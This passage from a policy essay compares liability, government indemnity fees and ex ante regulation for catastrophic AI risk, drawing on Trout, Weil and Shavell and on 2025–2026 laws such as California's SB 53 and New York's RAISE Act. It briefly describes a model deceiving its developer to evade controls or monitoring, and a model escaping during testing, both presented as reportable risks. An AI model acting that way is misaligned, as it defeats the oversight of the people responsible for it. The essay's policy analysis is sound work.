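In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) shares many of these doubts and adds that a developer facing such unpredictable awards might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. He proposes charging developers before any accident. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join a government indemnity program and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would pay for disasters that private insurers cannot cover.

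The fee would be the chance of each disaster multiplied by its harm. A government agency would estimate the harm, and experts would estimate the chance in a regular survey. In the invented case, if the developer trains one such model a year, the fee is $10 billion. If the experts agree that the safety measure halves the risk, buying it cuts the fee by $5 billion. The fee is far below the $810 billion an insurer would need, because the government could tax and borrow after the disaster instead of setting money aside.

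Governments have charged crude fees of this kind before. Nuclear operators once paid for federal indemnity according to each plant's maximum power, which gave them no reason to run the plants more safely. Trout wants fees based on risk, but one of his suggestions could have the same flaw. He would ask experts how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the experts considered nothing else, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same fee for models trained with the same amount. The $2 billion measure would pay for itself only if the experts also judged each developer's safeguards.

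### Paying for honest answers

The best-informed experts work for the developers, who would like the fee to be low. To get honest answers from these experts, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn the most for answers that are more common than the group predicted.

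Suppose 100 experts say whether a system's yearly risk of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. They typically predict that 20 percent will answer yes, but 30 percent do. Each expert who answers yes scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, about 0.41, and each who answers no scores the natural logarithm of 70/80, about –0.13. Multiplying the scores by a sum of money converts them into payments. The full method also rewards experts for accurate predictions.

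Honesty pays because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high tends to expect more yes answers than colleagues who disagree do. That expert therefore expects the group to underestimate how common yes answers will be, and sees yes as the answer most likely to earn money.

The organizers can pay everyone as soon as the survey closes, without waiting to see who was right. This is very useful for pricing extinction risk, since no one could settle an ordinary bet on extinction afterward. But the method rewards honest answers, and a group of experts can be honest and still be wrong. It also works only if each expert believes that most of the others will answer honestly. Trout would therefore fill most of the places with independent experts, fine anyone who colluded, and reward whistleblowers.

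Developers would still have a strong reason to lie. If the fee depended on the average of 100 estimates, a developer could save $100 million a year by changing its own answer from 1 in 1,000 to zero. Trout suggests either making the survey payments large enough to outweigh this, or ignoring a developer's answer when setting its own fee. The second option removes the gain from understating one's own risk, but each developer could still raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating their risk. Trout sees this incentive as a useful check on collusion, but it also rewards dishonesty, so the survey payments would have to outweigh it too.

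One advantage of the survey over a lawsuit is that a developer could reveal how dangerous it thinks a model is without publishing the secrets behind that judgment or giving evidence to a plaintiff. Trout says the few available studies of the method agree with the theory, but that the method needs more testing.

### Returning the money as safety research

Trout would spend part of the fees on research that helps developers reduce the risk, since each would otherwise leave the others to pay for it. He recommends quadratic financing, in which the government tops up private contributions. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of what each contributor gave:

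*(√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²*

If five developers each give $1 million, the square root of each contribution is 1,000 and the roots sum to 5,000. The project receives the square of that sum, $25 million, of which the government supplies $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million alone, the project receives $5 million and the government adds nothing. The government's money therefore goes to work that several developers find useful.

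A developer could easily cheat the rule by dividing its $5 million among five shell companies, and would collect the same $20 million. Developers would also choose projects that lower their fees, so they might favor research that reassures the experts over research that finds new dangers. Trout plans basic defenses against fraud and collusion, and thinks the projects would need little vetting.

### Why the fee is a tax

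Trout's program is a form of insurance for a disaster that kills a million people, because developers pay a fee beforehand and the government compensates the victims. But the government's promise would be worth no more than an insurer's if humanity went extinct, and Trout says in a footnote that governments are judgment-proof against this risk too. He also describes the fee as a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax set equal to the harm an activity does to others.

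A tax can still make a developer careful because it takes the money while the company is operating. A company that owes $10 trillion in damages after an accident can go bankrupt instead of paying. A tax avoids this problem because a company that cannot pay it is not allowed to train the model. If each life is valued at $10 million, a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 2.4 million would produce a tax equal to Anthropic's revenue of roughly $33 billion a year. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the tax would be $80 trillion, which would amount to a ban.

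The scheme therefore depends on the risk estimate. One of the people who bet on extinction put the yearly risk at 1 in 10 million, which would mean a fee of $8 billion. An expert who put it at 1 in 1,000 would set a fee 10,000 times as high. Even if the survey underestimated the invented catastrophe by only a factor of ten, the developer would reject the safety measure, just as it would if it made that mistake itself.

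Weil opposes a tax on AI risk for this reason. He argues that if officials could measure each system's risk before its release, they could simply decide whether to allow it. He would rather wait until a system has failed, when a jury has more evidence. Weil's award works only if there is a warning accident and the company is rich enough to pay. Trout's fee requires a good estimate earlier, but it is more likely to work for extinction risk because it doesn't depend on an earlier accident that someone can sue over.

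### Who sets the price?

Trout calls his program market-based because private experts compete to give the best estimates and developers choose which research to fund. But no developer would pay the fee voluntarily, and the part that covers extinction could buy it nothing of value. The government decides what a life is worth, whom to survey and who must pay. Under Weil's plan, judges and juries make such decisions. Both proposals therefore accept the main argument against relying on markets, that the price of these risks has to be set outside them.

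Once the price is set, each company decides how to respond, as it would in a market, and can choose better tests, a delay or a smaller model. Weil considers this the great advantage of liability over detailed rules, because officials who write rules must know both how large a risk is and what to do about it. A court or a tax authority needs to know only how large it is. That is less to know, but the size of the risk is what experts disagree about most.

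### Bills since 2025

Neither proposal appears to have become law anywhere by December 2026. Weil is still promoting his. According to a Harvard College (2026) notice for a February talk, his program includes punitive damages for uninsurable risks, and he regularly advises legislators. Ramakrishnan lists a new version of his original paper, now called *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

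Legislators and campaigners have shown more interest in ordinary liability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including any that killed at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage. It would declare frontier development abnormally dangerous, as Weil wants. But developers would pay only after harm had occurred, because the bill includes no award or fee for taking a risk that caused no harm. In the hypothetical catastrophe, the developer would owe $10 trillion and be unable to pay it.

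In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would let people sue over harmful AI products. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a company using a model might have to pay in place of an insolvent developer. Victims would then have another source of compensation, but still only after the harm. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" to include loss of control of a model and theft of its weights. A shared definition could help courts recognize a warning accident if a later law required them to charge for one.

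The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would move in the opposite direction by protecting developers from liability for certain "critical harms" if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The threshold for these harms is 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill. If it passed, a developer that met its conditions could cause a warning accident that killed 100 people and owe nothing for those deaths or for the million deaths it had risked.

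## When safety rules must come before the harm

When markets fail to price a risk, governments may not do any better. Ex ante regulation, meaning rules that bind before any harm occurs, is therefore justified only if officials can do something about these risks that courts, insurers, investors and customers cannot. Steven Shavell, who analyzed the judgment-proof company, also studied when a government should rely on lawsuits and when it should write rules.

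### Lawsuits or rules?

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the harm, whether they might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that governments have broadly chosen well by leaving the typical accident mainly to the courts and regulating activities that seriously threaten health or the environment.

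Lawsuits have the advantage when companies understand a risk better than officials do. As Shavell explains in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), officials who don't know how likely someone is to step on an exposed live wire can't set a sensible fine for leaving it there, but they can still make the owner pay if someone gets hurt. Frontier developers know far more about their models than any official does, so this difference in knowledge seems to favor handling AI through the courts.

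A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), works out what official ignorance costs. Companies in the model differ in the harm *H* they could do, but the regulator knows only the average, *E(H)*. It has to set one standard of care *s* for everybody, so it chooses the *s* that minimizes *s + p(s)E(H)*. The safer companies then spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each company chooses its own care *x* to minimize

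*x + p(x)·q·min(w, H)*

where *w* is what it can lose and *q* is the chance that someone sues it after an accident. Rules do better than lawsuits if *q* or *w* is low enough, or if the companies are similar enough.

Suppose two developers, each worth $1.75 trillion, both have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe. One catastrophe would kill a million people and the other 100,000. A $2 billion safety measure would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year at the more dangerous company and $500 million at the safer one. The threat of lawsuits would persuade neither to buy it. A rule requiring both to buy it would cost $4 billion and prevent $5.5 billion of harm, which is better than no rule, even though the safer company would spend more than the harm it prevents. But if there were three safer developers for every dangerous one, the rule would cost $8 billion and prevent only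 $6.5 billion. An official who could tell the companies apart could require the measure only where it is worth the cost, and there are few enough frontier developers to study each one individually.

Officials also know some things that companies do not. Shavell gives the example of a government that has learned an insecticide causes cancer. An intelligence agency might know which groups are trying to build biological weapons. A developer that underestimates this danger will take too little care, however rich it is.

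A strong reason to set safety rules in advance is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell thinks governments regulate theaters, food producers and nuclear plants largely because these businesses can do far more harm than they could pay for. A developer worth $1.75 trillion could pay less than a fifth of the $10 trillion loss in the hypothetical case.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit is another reason to set safety rules before the harm. Shavell's examples are a cancer that may or may not have come from a nuclear leak, and food poisoning that nobody can trace to a kitchen. If there were an even chance that nobody could prove which model a terrorist had used, the $875 million a year that the measure saves the developer would fall by half. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that courts could in principle make up for this by doubling the damages.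 But doubling the damages has no effect if the company already cannot pay them, and nobody could sue after extinction.

Lawsuits normally cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm has happened, while inspectors have to check people who may never hurt anyone. Shavell guesses that punishing every dangerous act would produce at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law does. But he has millions of drivers and icy sidewalks in mind, and there are only a few frontier developers. In the invented case, an agency with a budget of $200 million a year would cost 2 percent of the $10 billion of expected harm. By the estimates Shavell cites, lawsuits cost a dollar or more to administer for every dollar a victim receives. The larger drawback of regulating AI is probably the delay to useful models, which does not show up in an agency's budget.

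In Shavell's model, it is usually best to combine liability with safety rules. Liability pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the rules require, so officials can set a lower standard and burden the safer companies less. But when companies have so little at stake that lawsuits never push any of them past the standard, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the rules. An AI accident that killed 2,000 people would fall in the range where both help, since a large developer could pay the $20 billion in damages. Extinction is the extreme case in which liability adds nothing.

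### Why a fine after the disaster doesn't help

An enormous government fine meant to deter a catastrophe would be limited by the developer's assets, just as damages are. A bankrupt developer couldn't pay $10 trillion to either the Treasury or the families of the dead, and any fine it did pay would leave less for the victims' claims.

Whether a penalty deters a dangerous act can depend on when the penalty comes. In an example from Shavell, someone would gain 50 from an act that has a 10 percent chance of causing 1,000 in harm. If the penalty comes only after harm, the person must have at least 500 to lose for it to deter them. If the penalty is for the act itself, whether or not anyone gets hurt, having 50 to lose is enough.

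The same sum for the $2 billion measure looks like this:

| What triggers the penalty | Yearly chance that skipping the measure leads to it | Penalty needed to outweigh the $2 billion saved |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe, whatever care the developer took | An extra 1 in 2,000 | $4 trillion |
| A catastrophe, if the developer had skipped the measure | 1 in 1,000 | $2 trillion |
| An inspection that catches a tenth of violations | 1 in 10 | $20 billion |
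| An inspection that catches every violation | Certain | $2 billion |

A developer worth $1.75 trillion could pay either of the last two amounts. A large enough fine would deter it as long as inspectors had at least a 1 in 875 chance each year of catching it. The expected fine has to match only what the company saves by breaking the rule, not the harm it risks. That expected fine would still be $2 billion if the measure guarded against extinction, whereas a tax on a 1 in 1,000 extinction risk would be $80 trillion. The drawback is that officials have to know that the measure is worth requiring.

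Before a catastrophe happens, rules can require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders audit its safeguards, or report accidents while they are still small. Audits are important because they raise the chance of discovering a violation, which lowers the fine needed to deter it.

A fine still works only on people who respond to money, and Cristian Trout doubts that the leaders of the AI race would change course even for tens of billions of dollars. Officials can instead prevent the act. Shavell's example is fencing a reservoir rather than fining people who pollute it. A power to block a release works the same way, and it stops an executive who sincerely believes the model is safe as well as one who is gambling. The threat of a block can also be a strong incentive. If a blocked release cost the $1.75 trillion developer 1 percent of its value, a 12 percent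 chance of a block would make the $2 billion measure worth buying. Blocking releases does nothing about a model that escapes during testing, so some duties must also apply inside the company.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With every new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

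The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve death or injury, but one is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A court could do nothing about such an event because it has no victim, so the reporting requirement provides a warning that lawsuits would not.

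The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models, require an outside audit or let the state stop a release. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is what Anthropic takes in every 16 minutes at its revenue of about $33 billion a year. A developer that promised the $2 billion measure in its framework and secretly dropped it would save 2,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. The developer can also remove the promise openly, provided that it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

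SB 53 does not change liability, so victims keep whatever right they already had to sue for their losses. Its $1 million limit applies to penalties for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework, although Schwarcz and Wolff describe it as a limit on penalties for incidents that kill more than 50 people.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes that version as closer to California's law but still markedly different in places. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and private citizens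 cannot sue over violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

The most promising difference is a new office inside the state's financial regulator. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains that the office will register developers, charge them fees, issue regulations and report each year on AI safety risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that registration has opened. The office may be able to adapt its rules without waiting for the legislature, though it will not have large penalties to enforce them with.

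Both states weakened their original bills. New York's amendment cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final act left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections, which California has. A California State Assembly analysis records a similar cut in SB 53's maximum fine, from $10 million to $1 million. The cuts matter less than they seem to, since even $30 million is far less than the cost of the measure.

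Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, restores the audits. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It is separate from SB3444, the Illinois bill that would shield developers from some lawsuits. An auditor is much more likely than a catastrophe to reveal a missing precaution. But a fine the size of California's would not make a developer spend $2 billion on that precaution, even if discovery were certain.

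Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of them law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block dangerous models, a power that state law does not provide. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It is also the only one that clearly changes liability, making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

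Developers have accepted disclosure more readily than strong powers over releases or full liability. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the bill, officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would hardly count as imminent, so this power probably would not cover the invented case. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

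OpenAI backed SB3444, which by Shavell's reasoning is a bad trade for the public. An accident that killed 100 people would do $1 billion of harm. OpenAI could pay that, so liability works well at this scale, but the bill would remove it. In return, the public would get safety documents that California already requires.

### What regulators could get wrong

The most serious difficulty is that officials must know a precaution works before they require it. Schwarcz and Wolff see little consensus on how to make AI safe beyond broad ideas such as audits, testing and transparency. They concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing safeguards. A bad rule could waste billions of dollars and distract a developer's best engineers from a danger that only they had noticed.

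High stakes can justify a rule even when officials are unsure it will work. If the $2 billion measure either halves the risk or does nothing, it is worth requiring if it has at least a 40 percent chance of working. But this assumes the risk is 1 in 1,000. If it were 1 in 10,000, even a measure certain to halve it would prevent only $500 million of expected harm a year.

Regulators could take a more modest approach, modeled on fire codes. Shavell points out that officials require sprinklers and marked exits, which are plainly useful and easy to check, but don't usually regulate how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to test whether their models can help with biological weapons, and to protect model weights from theft, without telling them how to train the models. Such a code would not cover dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

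A regulator may also come to serve the companies it regulates. Officials need engineers who understand frontier models, and most of those engineers work for developers or might hope to. Developers' fees will also fund New York's new office. A captured regulator could be worse than none, because its approval would reassure customers and might persuade a jury that the company had been careful. Keeping liability alongside the rules gives some protection, because a jury sits for only one case and a company has no chance to build a long relationship with it.

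Safety rules can also fall behind the technology. About 17 months will pass between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of the year in which audits begin. If the tasks that AI agents can complete keep doubling in length every four months, as Trout and colleagues reported, they will be about 20 times as long by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it. California's law includes a process for keeping it current. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and companies the law covers. Courts are also slow, but their standard of reasonable care applies to a new kind of model on the day it appears.

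No state can solve the problem of foreign developers alone. Weil warns that strict liability rules could move AI development to countries without them, and the same is true of most domestic regulation. If the developer in the invented case moved abroad and dropped the measure, the risk would return to 1 in 1,000, and American officials could no longer monitor it. They could still bar the company from selling to American businesses, a market large enough to give them leverage. But they would have little leverage over a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, and a virus designed with that model would cross borders anyway. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's damages awards. Inspections and limits on release would also need agreements, and those would be harder to verify.

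Governments are another gap. Weil notes that many are immune from lawsuits and that officials respond more to politics than to damages. He sees this as a particular concern if governments take over the leading laboratories. SB 53 has a similar gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

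### Weil's case for liability

Weil knows these limits and still wants liability to be the centerpiece of AI governance, because it deals directly with the externality he considers the main problem. Liability also makes use of what developers know. A company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to look for precautions beyond those needed to pass an inspection, including ones no official has heard of.

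This argument is strong for accidents that a developer could pay for. In Shavell's model, liability also makes the more dangerous companies go beyond the minimum. For larger catastrophes, Weil relies on punitive damages, which fail if no smaller accident comes first.

Weil also concedes that liability cannot supply public goods. Many developers can use the same discovery about how to control a model without using it up, and the discovery is hard to keep secret once one of them uses it. Each therefore has a reason to let the others pay for the research. Weil suggests prizes, subsidies and private philanthropy. Rules alone don't solve this problem, because requiring a known precaution does not pay anyone to invent a better one. They may even discourage invention if a developer expects officials to make an expensive new safeguard compulsory as soon as it exists.

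Liability misses some harms because the chain of causes is too long. Weil's example is a developer that publishes details of how it trained its model. Slower rivals catch up, the leaders take less care under the pressure, and somebody eventually gets hurt. He thinks it would be neither fair nor feasible to make the first developer pay. A rule could in principle limit such publication, but it would also deny outsiders information that helps them judge the model's safety.

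### How disclosure helps courts and markets

Weil and the supporters of regulation can agree on disclosure, because lawsuits and markets both work badly when only the developer knows what it did. Legislators in New York and California had a similar idea. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that its aim is more transparency and that collective safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care. California's SB 53 contains the same sentence.

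Courts may gain the most from published frameworks, because a victim suing for negligence could use the developer's own framework to argue that the company knew what careful conduct required. If a developer redacts a published document, California requires it to keep the full version for five years, so the evidence should still exist when a plaintiff's lawyers ask for it. The law also protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. However, lawyers may advise developers to promise as little as possible. Requiring every framework to cover the same subjects limits this, but a company can still address each subject vaguely.

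Insurers could use the published risk assessments to tell careful clients from careless ones. Customers benefit too, because a large buyer can compare what two developers tested for before signing a contract. Congress didn't pass a broad law on reporting cyberattacks until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff think that starting twenty years earlier would have taught everyone more about which protections work and produced a stronger insurance market. AI laws are starting much sooner in the technology's life.

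Better information makes each of these channels work better, but it does not raise the limit on what each can do. An insurer with perfect data about a developer would still not have $10 trillion to pay a claim, and a perfectly informed court could not collect that much from the developer. Disclosure is therefore most useful for accidents whose damage a developer could pay for, and for showing officials which larger dangers need a binding rule.

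California's version also keeps some of the most useful facts from the market. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law, partly because they might help an attacker. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of the incidents, but only in anonymous, combined form. Insurers won't be able to tell from these summaries whether a developer applying for a policy has had an incident.
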